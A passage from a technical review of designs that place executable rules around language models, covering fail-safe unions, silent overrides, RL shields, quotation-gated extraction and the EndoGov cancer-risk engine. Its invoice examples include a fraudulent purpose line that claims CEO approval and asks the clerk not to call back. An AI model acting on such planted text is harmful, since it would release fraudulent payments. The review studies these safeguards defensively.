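Adding another source to this formula can raise the maximum but never lower it. A new check therefore can't weaken the old ones, and a lenient model can't release a payment that the rules would hold. Access-control systems have long used the same principle, called "deny overrides", in which one denial outweighs any number of permissions.

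In Handschuh and colleagues' example, a payment of 8,400 exceeds the desk's limit of 5,000. Its purpose line contains a claim that the CEO approved it by phone and a request that the clerk not call back. The rules hold the payment because of its amount. If the payment were for 4,000 and went to an account that nobody had blocked, the rules would release it, and only a model that can read the purpose line could stop it.

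The design must also specify what happens when a source gives no usable verdict. In a *strict union*, a failed call or an unreadable reply counts as "hold", so a model outage stops all releases. If that would be too disruptive, designers can choose a *rule floor*, in which the rules' verdict stands alone while the model is unavailable. Handschuh and colleagues advise recording in the outcome that the model was unavailable.

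A hackathon team tested a strict union in an invoice-paying agent that ran on Apertus v1.5 8B, a small open model. The test used 500 synthetic invoices, including 300 that the agent must not pay. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, and code checks alone paid 89. The union paid none, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 1.3%. It also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2.

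An earlier blind run was less favourable. Of 600 invoices that the agent must not pay, the model alone paid 337, the code checks alone paid 174, and the union of the two paid 29, or almost 5%. The team added more checks after that run, so the later result of zero may partly reflect what they learned from earlier failures. Handschuh and colleagues took all these figures from the team's result files and did not rerun the tests.

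Even in the blind run, combining the model with the checks helped because they tended to miss different invoices. The model paid 56% of the 600 bad invoices, and the checks let 29% through. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have missed about 98 of the same invoices, but both missed only 29. Two models with similar training would probably share more of their mistakes, so combining them would help less.

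How much false alarms matter depends on how rare bad invoices are. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 100 are bad. At the false-alarm rates in the main test, the union would hold about 350 legitimate invoices, compared with about 100 for the model alone. Each additional source can add more false alarms. These holds may be acceptable if a clerk can clear a held invoice within a day.

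Handschuh and colleagues recommend the union only where a mistake on the strict side does much less harm than one on the lenient side, and where somebody will follow up on a cautious outcome. They advise against it where the strict outcome is itself harmful, as when the system withholds an emergency call. The union also suits endometrial cancer poorly. If designers treated a higher risk group as the stricter outcome, a union could never apply the POLE rule, which lowers the risk group to spare some patients unnecessary treatment, so patient TCGA-AP-A051 would remain "high".

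### Silent Rule Override

Code outside the rule layer can also change a model's verdict before the rules receive it, so neither the rules nor the record show the correction. Handschuh and colleagues call this a *Silent Rule Override*. The code might be a text pattern that turns "no" into "yes", or a clean-up step that adjusts a value. The final decision may well be right, but nobody can tell whether it came from the model or from the correction.

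They found an example in the code of a comparison system from the same hackathon. A model judged whether a person's answer met a criterion, and a function then rewrote the judgement in three situations:

- If a text pattern classed the answer as vague, "yes" became "no".
- If the model had replied "unclear", the pattern settled the matter in either direction.
- If the system couldn't reach the model, the function recorded "yes".

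The only trace of the change was a note in the verdict's explanation. The rules processed the altered verdict as if it were the model's own.

From the outside, this system resembled a Fail-Safe Union. The first of the three changes would be acceptable in a Fail-Safe Union because it can only make the outcome stricter, but the other two could loosen it. The third is the most dangerous because an outage would look like a series of approvals. Another hackathon entry had a similar fault and recorded a reply in the wrong format as "clean".

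Silent overrides also distort measurements. If a function corrects some of the model's answers before they are stored, a test of the stored answers measures the model and the function together. A team that later swaps the model, or deletes the function as dead code, may see the error rate change without knowing why.

The remedy is to store the model's original reply and write the correction as a rule that takes that reply as input. The record then contains the proposal, the rule and the result as separate entries. Handschuh and colleagues apply this strictly and would not let code change the German "ja" to "yes" without recording the change, because that is a guess about what the model meant. Their system asks the model again and includes the formatting problem in the new prompt.

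### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A *shield* keeps it from taking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes shields that act before the agent chooses an action from those that act after. A *preemptive shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed shield*, much like a post-hoc rule wrapper, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

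One of their examples is an agent that controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. While the valve is open, up to two litres flow in each second, and it must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres could overflow the tank, because six litres could enter before the valve can close. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres.

A filter that received only "open" couldn't apply this rule, because the same action is fine at 50 litres. Post-posed shields therefore receive the history and the current observation as well as the proposed action, according to the formal definition in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

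Alshiekh and colleagues build both kinds of shield from the same calculation, which finds the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. Both permit exactly the actions that lead to such states, so they offer the same guarantee, but the agent can end up taking a different safe action under each. A simple post-posed shield substitutes a fixed safe action that may be a poor choice. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a general weakness, because the system may perform worse even though it stays safe.

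Alshiekh and colleagues propose that the agent rank its actions so that the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one. If the agent ranks every action and would otherwise always take the top one, the result is the same as removing the unsafe actions before it chooses. Similarly, when a rule only excludes some labels, a wrapper can choose the most probable label that remains.

Training an agent with its shield makes a larger difference than changing how the shield picks actions. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compares agents trained with a shield to agents given one only after training. In one task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The average penalty was 6,912 for agents trained with the shield and 11,371 for those given it afterwards. Letting a shield added after training pick the safe action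 with the lowest penalty reduced the average only to 10,768. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without the shield may learn a strategy that relies on actions the shield will forbid.

An earlier paper, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), compared methods that restrict the choice beforehand with methods that correct it afterwards on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a small drone. All of them kept the system safe, and replacing unsafe actions after the choice performed best on average across five learning algorithms. This appears to contradict the previous result, but these agents trained with the correction already in place. Together, the two studies suggest that whether the agent learned with the rule active matters more than whether the rule acts before or after the choice.

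When a shield changes an action, it also changes the situation in which the agent acts next, whereas a wrapper that relabels one patient does not affect the next patient. The POLE rule also permits only one label, so there is no choice of replacement. Despite these differences, the point about training may also apply to wrappers. Since a wrapper decides every case with a detected trigger, engineers could train the model only on the remaining cases. The model would then no longer have to learn from high-grade tumours labelled "low", and could devote its capacity to the patients whose labels it decides.

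## Extracting evidence that rules can use

A rule-governed structure is only as reliable as the evidence in its fields. Engineers now often use a language model to fill these fields from free text, such as letters and contracts. The model's output sometimes includes things that the document does not contain, and wrong readings are hard to tell from correct ones because both are fluent. A careful design therefore includes a check on each reading before any rule can use it.

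### From a contract to a field

Handschuh and colleagues demonstrate their "Model as Sensor" pattern on a two-sentence contract. It names Beta GmbH as the provider and Acme AG as the customer, and puts the agreement under Swiss law. The fact that Acme AG is the customer becomes an evidence field in four steps:

1. An engineer writes a schema, which lists the fields that each kind of document may fill. A contract may fill "customer" and "provider".
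2. A rule requests a model call for the unread document. The model returns each statement as a row with a field name, a value and a quotation: "customer", "Acme AG" and "Acme AG (the Customer)".
3. Ordinary code searches the contract for the quotation and records whether it occurs there word for word.
4. A rule accepts the row if the code found the quotation and the schema allows the field.

The prompt also includes an instruction to extract the governing law, which the schema doesn't list for contracts. A row about Swiss law would have a genuine quotation, but the rules would still reject it as "not a statement this kind of document can make". They would reject a row with an invented quotation for a different reason. The system keeps rejected rows with the reasons for rejection, and accepted rows with their source, model, prompt version and date. If the model reports a confidence score,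 the system stores it, but no acceptance rule uses it.

A plausible but wrong value can pass all of these checks. If the model names Beta GmbH as the customer and quotes "Beta GmbH (the Provider)", the quotation is real and the field is allowed, so the rules accept a false fact. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend a second check, either by a person or against other data. In one variant, several models answer the same question. A rule accepts their answer if they agree and passes the case on if they don't.

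### Unknown, false and failed

A field may be empty because the contract names no customer, or because the model never answered. The first case requires asking the client, whereas the second requires trying the model again. Handschuh and colleagues therefore distinguish four results: a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, a judgement of "unclear", and a fact that remains unknown. In their contract example, when a call fails, the system marks the document as not read and shows the error message beside it.

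Treating "unknown" as "false" is often harmless. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, point out that a rule that only joins conditions with "and" doesn't fire if any condition is unknown or false. The difference matters when a rule depends on something being absent. The invented spacecraft statute exempts applicants aged 60 or over unless the mission is orbital. If the file doesn't mention the mission type and the system assumes the mission is not orbital, it grants an exemption without evidence.

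EndoGov's molecular component has a formula with the same weakness. It checks for a POLE mutation, then for a defect in DNA mismatch repair, then for abnormal p53, and puts all remaining patients in the "no specific molecular profile" (NSMP) group. The formula is safe only if all three tests have results, because a missing p53 result would otherwise have the same effect as a normal one.

Designers can try to prevent such gaps by asking the model each question in both directions, such as whether a witness's statement was made in court and whether it was made out of court. Sadowski and Chudziak earlier found that this reduced false alarms on hearsay. In their 2026 study, they tested it again with 11 models on hearsay, clinical-trial eligibility, and whether a scientific text applies a method to a task, and the average F1 score fell from 79.8% to 74.8%.

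### A quotation gate for medical bills

In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to check whether a fee catalogue and the treatment notes support the items on a doctor's bill. Their "contract" specifies what each part of the system may decide and what it must record.

The system has two layers. The rule layer uses only structured data. It finds the catalogue edition in force on the treatment date, looks up each code, compares the total quantity with the maximum, and checks whether any two codes exclude each other. The language layer calls a model once for each item that has a rule. The model receives the notes, the item and the catalogue's requirements for it, and classifies the notes as supporting the item, contradicting it, or lacking required information.

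If the model returns "support" or "contradict", it must also copy a passage from the notes. Code then searches the notes for that passage and, if it finds no match, replaces the verdict with "decision basis incomplete". A failed call produces the same result, but the system records a different cause. A verdict of missing information has no passage to quote, so the model lists the missing details instead.

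The most severe finding on any item then determines the outcome for the whole bill, in this order:

1. *Not supported*: the notes contradict an item, or the bill breaks a rule.
2. *Not evaluable*: the system has no applicable rule or no usable assessment.
3. *Insufficient documentation*: a required detail is missing.
4. *Supported*: every item and every rule check passed.

The model never decides about the bill as a whole, and a failed model call can't cause a bill to be approved or a violation to be missed. A bill that exceeds a maximum quantity is "not supported" even if every model call fails.

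Hölter and colleagues tested the system on 36 synthetic bills with 83 items. The synthetic catalogue imitates the German fee schedule and has two editions of 14 codes each. Claude Fable 5 drafted the cases, and two of the researchers revised them. Four open models each processed all the bills once under each of three conditions. The first used the full contract, and the second kept the contract but removed the documentation requirements from the catalogue. In the third, an end-to-end baseline, the model received the whole catalogue and all the instructions in one prompt and decided the bill itself, with no rule checks and no gate. The table shows how many of the 36 outcomes were correct, with the number of bills wrongly approved in brackets.

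| Model | Full contract | Contract without documentation requirements | End-to-end baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 28 (0) | 31 (2) | 35 (0) |
| MedGemma 27B | 22 (5) | 20 (10) | 19 (14) |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 (0) | 31 (3) | 32 (2) |
| Qwen3 4B | 28 (1) | 32 (1) | 32 (0) |

The contract did better than the baseline for MedGemma and Qwen3 14B and worse for the other two models. Across all four, it got 111 of 144 outcomes right, compared with 118 for the baseline, but it wrongly approved only 6 bills instead of 16. An insurer might accept that trade-off, because a clerk can still review a bill that the system did not approve. But most of the improvement came from MedGemma. Gemma's baseline got 35 bills right and wrongly approved none, so the contract only added errors for that model.

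The documentation requirements did help models detect missing information, which was their purpose. Of the 14 items with missing information, the number detected rose from 7 to 13 for Gemma when the requirements were included, from 0 to 5 for MedGemma, from 11 to 14 for Qwen3 14B, and from 11 to 12 for Qwen3 4B. A model is more likely to detect a gap if the schema lists what should be there.

Deriving the outcome from the item verdicts also prevented a contradiction. One bill contained the code "I1", which isn't in the catalogue. In the baseline, Qwen3 14B found that no rule applied to this item but still approved the bill. Under the contract, the same finding made the bill "not evaluable".

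The quotation gate did less well. Across the 632 items the models had to assess under the two contract conditions, the gate rejected 21 verdicts, 19 of which had been correct. In one case, the notes stated that the doctor had not performed the billed examination. Gemma correctly answered that the notes contradicted the item but copied no passage, so the bill came out as "not evaluable" instead of "not supported". When the researchers removed the documentation requirements, Gemma gave the same answer and quoted the right sentence, and the outcome was correct.

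The gate is also easy to pass, because a single matching letter or digit is enough. In this test it mostly caught models that failed to quote, and few that had misread the notes. Asking for a quotation might still make a model read more carefully, but the study can't show this because no condition removed only the gate. The baseline's task was also easy in one respect, because both editions of the catalogue together had only 28 entries and fitted in the prompt.

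### Reading 100 agreements once

Extraction has a clearer advantage when many questions draw on the same documents. Handschuh and colleagues tested this on 100 agreements made up of 376 documents. A model working alone correctly answered questions about single decisions and questions that took four steps of reasoning. But when a question asked for a complete list, none of the model's six attempts at low reasoning effort produced an exact one. When the model instead extracted fields from the documents, and rules then compiled the lists, the system answered all 10 test questions correctly. A completeness check also ensured that no wrong answer went unnoticed.

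The extraction had a one-time cost of 43.6 cents. The model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so counting only model fees, the extraction becomes cheaper after about 37 questions. The model alone didn't produce a correct list, so its lower cost hardly matters for lists. For a few simple questions about the agreements, it was accurate and much cheaper.

The same design lowered a weaker model's score. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 60% on an extraction task by itself and 45% with the quotation rule, because it often found the right value but couldn't copy the supporting words exactly. Handschuh and colleagues conclude that the acceptance rule must suit the model's ability to quote. Their catalogue includes a pattern for answering users, "Model Selects, Rules Write", that could be adapted here. The sentences would be numbered, the model would return a number, and code would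 insert the passage. This would remove copying errors, although the model could still choose the wrong passage.

### Decorative Check

A strict check can reject good evidence, but some checks have no effect. Handschuh and colleagues call a check *decorative* if the system computes and records its result but no rule uses it. Such a check looks like a safeguard in a design review. Examples are a quotation test that doesn't influence acceptance, a confidence score that is only logged, and a validation step whose failure doesn't stop the action.

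The paper's contract example appears to have a gap. The code searches for the quotation and records whether the value occurs inside it, but no rule in the printed program uses the second result. If the model gave "Beta GmbH" as the customer and quoted "Acme AG (the Customer)", the code would record the mismatch, but the rules would still accept the row. Adding one condition to the acceptance rule would fix this.

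Handschuh and colleagues suggest finding decorative checks by drawing a graph of which rules read which results and looking for results with no outgoing arrow. A simpler test is to make the check fail on purpose. If the decision stays the same in every case where it should change, the check is decorative.

### Evidence without a sentence to quote

Because a microscope slide contains no text to search, EndoGov's slide component uses a pretrained network to turn the slide into a long list of numbers. It then compares this list with the average for each of six tumour categories among the training patients, and the closest average determines the tumour type. In cross-validation on 530 patients, this gave the right type 82% of the time.

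For patients without a direct DNA result, the molecular component converts the RNA profile into numbers and matches it to the closest of four molecular groups. RNA shows which genes are active, so it can reveal only the usual consequences of a POLE mutation, not the mutation itself. The component stores the source of each result and a confidence value, which is 1.0 for DNA and a similarity score for RNA. The source label partly serves the purpose of a quotation by showing a doctor what the field is based on. Two of the three oncologists who reviewed EndoGov's output for Dai and colleagues independently called the label clinically valuable.

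Dai and colleagues audited how often the system detected the evidence that its most important rules need. They examined 212 patients with a POLE mutation or abnormal p53:

| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Trigger detected | 201 |
| Trigger missed, risk group still correct | 6 |
| Trigger missed, risk group wrong | 5 |

All 201 patients with a detected trigger received the risk group that the rule requires. The *conditional violation rate* (C-LVR), which is the share of cases with a detected trigger whose final decision contradicts the rule, was therefore 0% in this audit. The *end-to-end violation rate* (E2E-LVR) also takes account of missed triggers. It is the share of all cases with a true trigger in which the system missed the trigger and got the decision wrong:

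E2E-LVR = 5 / 212 = 2.4%

A system that missed half its triggers could still have a C-LVR of 0%, so the C-LVR means little without the E2E-LVR. But even the E2E-LVR doesn't count a missed fact if the result is still correct. In six patients, the system missed the decisive fact, but the remaining evidence happened to lead to the same risk group.

The audit also found eight false triggers, which can do harm too. A low-risk patient wrongly recorded as having abnormal p53 could receive treatment she doesn't need. In a wider count of 12 false triggers, nearly all the patients still got the correct risk group, but Dai and colleagues attribute this to coincidence and warn against relying on it. All 15 errors in EndoGov's external test also came from misread molecular evidence.

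The audit's 11 missed triggers conflict with another result in the paper. Dai and colleagues also report that direct DNA results revealed every POLE mutation, repair defect and abnormal p53 in the main group of patients. They don't explain the conflict, which makes the audit harder to interpret. The two counts may use different reference labels.

### DNA and RNA

EndoGov assigned the correct final risk group to 98.6% of the 365 patients with direct DNA evidence and to 85.2% of the 176 whose molecular group it inferred from RNA. Dai and colleagues attribute the 13.4-percentage-point gap to the lack of a DNA test, and they call RNA inference the largest remaining safety bottleneck.

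Much of the gap may reflect differences between the patients instead of worse evidence. Judging by the reported counts, all 176 patients in the RNA group appear to belong to the NSMP group, which has no decisive molecular finding. Their risk depends on a combination of stage, grade and other features, so they are harder to classify whatever the source of the evidence. EndoGov was right for 85.3% of all NSMP patients, almost exactly its accuracy in the RNA group. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the RNA method on patients who also have DNA results and compare the answers.

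Other evidence also suggests that RNA inference is weak. When Dai and colleagues matched RNA profiles to molecular groups without any other information, they got only 9.1% right, while random guessing among four groups would get 25%. This is hard to reconcile with their report that the RNA route correctly identified 94% of NSMP patients. Still, a hospital without DNA tests has good reason to follow their advice and send RNA-based cases to a person.

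Better rules can't compensate for evidence that is hard to extract. In Sadowski and Chudziak's study, a logic program that combined the extracted facts reached an F1 score of 74.5% on clinical-trial eligibility, while models that combined their own facts reached 54.6%. On hearsay, the logic program scored 75.9% and the models 75.2%. Hearsay depends on why a lawyer is introducing a statement, which takes interpretation to decide, and the logic program had to rely on the models' interpretations.

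Correct facts aren't enough either if no rule can turn them into an answer. The same researchers tried to diagnose respiratory infections from symptoms and patient history. Their pipeline extracted the facts correctly but had an F1 score of 0.145, while a model given a few solved examples scored 0.979. Several diseases share the same symptoms, so the right diagnosis depends on how common each disease is, which the rules could not express.

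### Which evidence deserves a second look

Checking every field twice takes a lot of work, and many mistakes don't affect the decision. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines evidence as *decision-critical* if changing it could change the decision while the rules and all other evidence stay the same. Suppose a benefit requires both residence and employment. Evidence about residence is critical for an applicant who has a job, because a mistake could reverse the decision, but not for an applicant without a job, who would be refused either way.

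When the rules are executable and the fields are filled in, a program can find which fields affect the decision by trying each possible value and rerunning the rules. For patient TCGA-AP-A051, changing the POLE field to "not mutated" makes the serous rule apply and moves the patient from low risk to high. Changing the tumour type has no effect as long as the POLE rule applies. A laboratory with time for one repeat test should therefore repeat the POLE test.

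Zhang and colleagues address a harder situation, in which a model has the text of the rule and the case but no list of field values. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on cases about contracts and eligibility that people had already annotated. The training had three main steps:

1. GPT-5.4 edited one piece of evidence at a time, for example by reversing it, weakening it or replacing it with something irrelevant.
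2. A model judged whether the affected condition was now satisfied, not satisfied or unknown, and code applied the rule to find the new decision. The code also calculated the decision for the states that no edit had produced.
3. The small model learned to predict the decision for each state, and a fixed formula combined these predictions:

P(decision changes) = Σ q(s) × P(different decision | s)

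The sum runs over the three states, and q(s) is the estimated probability that the condition is in state s after the edit. Suppose the rules originally approved the claim of an applicant with a job, and an edit leaves residence satisfied with probability 0.2, not satisfied with probability 0.7 and unknown with probability 0.1. The decision then changes with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. For an applicant without a job, every state leads to "no", so the probability of a change is zero.

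After training on pairs of original and edited cases, the model needs only the original case, with one piece of evidence marked, to predict whether changing that evidence could change the decision. It was right on 68.3% of 207 test items, compared with 63.8% for the best of six comparison methods and 60.1% for the same model without special training. The correct answer was "no" for 122 of the items, so always answering "no" would have scored 58.9%.

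The method clearly teaches the model something, but an error rate of almost one in three is too high for deciding which evidence can go unchecked. The test also covered only rules that join conditions with "and" or "or", and only one piece of evidence at a time. If an applicant fails on both residence and employment, neither is critical alone, but misreading both documents could lead to the denial of a valid claim. A program that reruns executable rules would also miss this unless it changes fields in combination.

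### Fields that carry more than their names

An evidence field can also contain information beyond what its name describes. This problem is best known from *concept bottleneck models*, neural networks that first score named concepts, such as "high grade", and then predict the label from those scores. These models resemble a rule-governed structure with a learned final step. Their scores can contain information beyond the named concepts, which is called *concept leakage*.

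Suppose such a network gives most high-grade tumours a grade score of 0.97, but gives those with a POLE mutation 0.91. A doctor would read both as "high grade", but the final step can learn that 0.91 goes with low risk. The visible explanation would then omit the real reason for the label. If a pathologist confirmed the grade by setting the score to 1.0, that signal would be lost and the label might change to "high". *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how such leakage makes a model harder to interpret and to correct by hand.

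*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes *task leakage*, in which a score carries extra information about the label, from *inter-concept leakage*, which involves information shared between concepts. The grade score in this example has both. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures task leakage for each concept with this formula:

leakage = max(0, I(score; label) / H(label) − I(true concept; label) / H(label))

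H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the evidence, and I is how much of that uncertainty the score or the true concept removes. If knowing the true grade removes 20% of the uncertainty and the network's grade score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. The result can be zero even when information has leaked, because an inaccurate score also loses some information about the true grade, and this loss can cancel out the leak.

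*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, each from a single training run. ECBM predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so it has no need to encode extra information in them. This also means the concepts don't explain the prediction, even though they may be free of leakage.

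Other tests check directly for the hidden route. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels no longer match the images. If the model still predicts well, the information must be reaching it another way. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines models that classify photographs of birds, including one that keeps a long list of numbers behind each visible concept score. A simple classifier trained on those hidden numbers was 5.3 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the visible scores, and 16.3 points more accurate in a harder version of the test.

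Typed fields prevent part of this leakage. A rule that reads "grade: high" treats scores of 0.91 and 0.97 the same, and some concept bottleneck models get a similar effect by rounding each score to yes or no. But a yes-or-no field can still leak information if training rewards the extractor for getting the final decision right. The extractor may learn to report high-grade POLE-mutated tumours as "low grade" because that produces the right risk group.

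The safer approach is to train the extractor only on the fact it is supposed to report. EndoGov does this for tumour type by calculating its averages from pathology labels, not risk groups. However, its reports sometimes include more than facts. For patient TCGA-D1-A17N, the slide component reported "high-intermediate" risk with a confidence of 0.5, after an ambiguous match on grade. The guideline table led to the correct answer, low risk. The opinion was openly labelled, but a risk group in a slide report can still influence a decision that the design reserves for the rules.

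## Applying rules and handling the cases they leave open

Once the evidence fields are filled, the system still has to reach a decision. Several rules may match the same patient and give different answers, and for many patients no mandatory rule matches. In EndoGov, cases that a mandatory rule settles take the *hard path*, where ordinary code applies the rule. All others take the *soft path*, where the system weighs several findings together.

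### EndoGov's rule engine

Dai and colleagues compiled twelve rules from the guidelines and gave each a priority number, with smaller numbers for stronger rules. Priorities 1 to 4 belong to the hard path and priority 10 to the soft path. The table lists ten of the rules under descriptive names, omitting a rule that rates stage IVB as high risk (priority 4) and a default for patients who match no other rule.

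Stage IA means the tumour has grown through less than half of the womb's muscle wall, and stage IB means it has grown through half or more. At stage II it has reached the cervix, and at stages III and IV it has spread further.

| Rule | Priority | Condition | Risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLE | 1 | POLE mutation | Low |
| p53 | 2 | Abnormal p53, any stage | High |
| p53 exception | 2 | Abnormal p53, stage IA, no growth into the muscle wall | High-intermediate |
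| Repair defect | 3 | DNA mismatch repair defect, stage II or above | High-intermediate |
| Advanced stage | 4 | Stage III or above | High |
| Tumour type | 4 | Serous, clear-cell or undifferentiated | High |
| NSMP low | 10 | No specific molecular profile (NSMP), stage IA, endometrioid type, grade 1–2 | Low |
| NSMP intermediate | 10 | NSMP, stage IB or grade 3 | Intermediate |
| Repair defect, early | 10 | Repair defect, stage IA or IB | Intermediate |
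| Repair defect, raised | 10 | Repair defect, with tumour cells in vessels or deep growth into the muscle wall | High-intermediate |

For each patient, the engine works through these steps:

1. It copies the findings from the three specialist reports into fixed fields: molecular group, stage, tumour type, grade, depth of growth into the muscle wall, and whether tumour cells have entered blood or lymph vessels.
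2. It tests every rule against the fields and keeps all that match.
3. It follows stored links from each matched rule to the guideline clauses behind it, and adds those clauses to the record.
4. If any hard rule matches, it selects the one with the lowest priority number. Further links mark some rules as exceptions to others.
5. If no hard rule matches, the soft path proposes a risk group.
6. The validator checks the proposal.

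Dai and colleagues write the matching and selection as

R(X) = { r : match(r, X) = 1 }

r* = arg min p(r), for r in R(X)

Here X stands for the filled fields, R(X) for the set of matching rules and p(r) for the priority number of rule r. "Arg min" picks the matching rule with the smallest priority number, r*, and the risk group of r* becomes the proposed decision.

Suppose a patient has abnormal p53 and a serous tumour at stage III. The p53, advanced-stage and tumour-type rules all match, with priorities 2, 4 and 4, so the engine selects the p53 rule and returns "high". The record lists all three rules, so a doctor who doubts the p53 result can see that the other two lead to the same group and that repeating the test is unlikely to change the group.

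On the hard path, the selection needs no language model and takes milliseconds. Running the twelve rules can't show whether they match the guideline.

### Three reports that disagree

Patient TCGA-D1-A17N has an endometrioid tumour, the most common type, at stage IA and grade 2, with no specific molecular profile. EndoGov's three specialist components gave three different opinions about her risk:

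| Component | Opinion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology | High-intermediate | 0.5 |
| Molecular | Intermediate | 0.6 |
| Clinical | Low | 0.9 |

No mandatory rule matched the patient's case, so it went down the soft path. The system retrieved 20 guideline passages and applied the row of the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) risk table that assigns low risk to tumours with her combination of findings. The reference label was also "low".

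Combining the opinions would have been less reliable. A majority vote has no winner, and choosing the strictest opinion gives "high-intermediate". If low, intermediate and high-intermediate count as 0, 1 and 2, the confidence-weighted average is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.9) / 2.0 = 0.8, which is closest to "intermediate". Choosing the most confident opinion gives the correct answer, "low", but only because that component happened to be right. The guideline table uses only the facts, not these opinions.

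However, the facts also conflicted. The pathology component's output came from an ambiguous match between the slide and grade 3 tumours. If the engine had put grade 3 into the field, the "NSMP intermediate" rule would have applied and placed her in a higher risk group. The outcome therefore depended on the first step, which the published algorithm summarises as "ExtractEvidence" without a rule for choosing between two conflicting values. A designer could add one, for instance that a pathologist's written grade outranks a network's estimate.

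### Four ways to settle the open cases

The simplest option is a lookup table like the one used to decide this case. The same field values always give the same answer, and an auditor can point to the row that produced it. But a table covers only the combinations its writers foresaw. In EndoGov's rules, a grade 2 endometrioid NSMP tumour at stage II matches only the default. A table also applies sharp cutoffs to continuous findings, so a tumour that has grown through 49% of the muscle wall can be put in a different group from one that has grown through 51%.

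A *logistic regression* replaces the rows with points. Each field value adds or subtracts points for each risk group, and a formula turns the totals into probabilities:

P(group k) = exp(total for k) / Σ exp(total for each group)

It returns an answer for every combination, and its probabilities can show that two groups were close. But it needs labelled patients to learn the points from, and there is no guideline clause to cite for its answers. It can contradict a row of the guideline, and it misses effects that arise only from a combination of findings unless an engineer adds that combination as a separate field. Dai and colleagues suggest it for hospitals that can't run a language model.

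EndoGov first applies the table, then calls a language model if confidence is below a set threshold. The model receives the matched rules, their source clauses and up to 25 related items from a library of 11 guidelines and 14 expert consensus documents. The model can handle combinations that no row covers and explain how it weighed them. A soft-path case takes about four seconds and costs about half a cent on average. Using a language model sacrifices some repeatability, because a different model can give a different answer. With GPT-4o, three runs on 50 patients gave identical results, but replacing it with either of two open models lowered accuracy.

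Limiting the model to retrieved clauses doesn't ensure that it follows them. Patient TCGA-AX-A05Z had a grade 2 NSMP tumour at stage IB, with no tumour cells in vessels. The printed rules classify this combination as intermediate risk, and a conventional fusion model predicted the same. EndoGov's language model output "high-intermediate". Dai and colleagues present this as the correct answer and an example of good reasoning, so either the printed rule or the example must be wrong.

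What the model retrieves also depends on how the library links its documents. Dai and colleagues score a possible link between two medical terms from different documents as

link score = similarity × (a + b) / 2

where a and b are the authority weights of the two documents, and they create a link if the score exceeds 0.6. Guidelines have a weight of 1, and consensus documents have weights of 0.20, 0.25 or 0.33. Since similarity can't exceed 1, two consensus documents can never be linked, and those with the lowest weight can't even be linked to a guideline. This keeps weak sources from dominating, but Dai and colleagues included the consensus documents to help with the cases that guidelines leave unclear.

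The fourth option is to send open cases to a person, who can examine the patient, order another test or notice something that isn't recorded in any field. This takes time, and two doctors may decide differently. If EndoGov sent every soft-path case to a doctor, the doctor would have to decide for 48% of patients.

Handschuh and colleagues describe a compromise in which a model assesses each open case but does not decide it. In their example, the rules admit one applicant to a master's programme, reject another, and leave open a third, who has a degree from Bologna and an English test score of 7.0. The model writes an assessment of the third applicant, which an admissions officer receives as a note with the file. If the call to the model fails, the note records the failure. Answers that recur can later become new rules. Handschuh and colleagues insist that the gate should depend on the rules'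 own result or a measured error rate, never on the model's stated confidence. They have run this design only as a demonstration, so nobody yet knows how strongly the notes influence officers.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, the language model was more accurate than the regression, which was more accurate than the table. A hospital that values repeatable decisions might still prefer the table and have people decide the cases that have no row in it.

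### Ties and overlapping rules

The formula for r* gives a unique answer only when a single matching rule has the lowest priority number. The p53 rule and its exception both have priority 2, so the formula gives no unique answer for a patient who matches both. EndoGov can resolve this with the stored link that marks one rule as an exception to the other. If rules of equal priority still give different risk groups, EndoGov chooses the higher one. It has to apply the exception link first, because otherwise the exception would never take effect.

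This exception caused the only two rule violations that Dai and colleagues found among 224 patients with a detected trigger. Both patients had abnormal p53, and the program wrongly applied the exception to them. The error was in the code, so it occurred whichever language model the system used. The audit of 212 patients that found no violations had excluded both as borderline cases.

Two of the soft rules for repair defects also overlap. A stage IB tumour has by definition grown deeply into the muscle wall, so it matches both the "early" rule, which gives intermediate risk, and the "raised" rule, which gives high-intermediate. If the engine resolves the overlap by choosing the higher risk, the "early" rule never determines the result for a stage IB tumour, even though its condition explicitly includes that stage.

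Rules with different priority numbers can also cause trouble. A stage III tumour with a repair defect matches both the repair-defect rule (priority 3, high-intermediate) and the advanced-stage rule (priority 4, high). Under the formula, the repair-defect rule takes precedence, which puts the patient in a lower risk group than a stage III patient without the defect. But Dai and colleagues report that the advanced-stage rule settled 54 of the 279 hard-path cases and the repair-defect rule settled none. The running program seems to order these rules differently from the printed table.

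Dai and colleagues say that engineers can add a rule by giving it a condition and a priority, without modifying the existing ones. The existing rules keep their wording, but the new rule may change which patients' cases they decide. Twelve rules make 66 pairs to check for overlaps, and 100 rules make 4,950.

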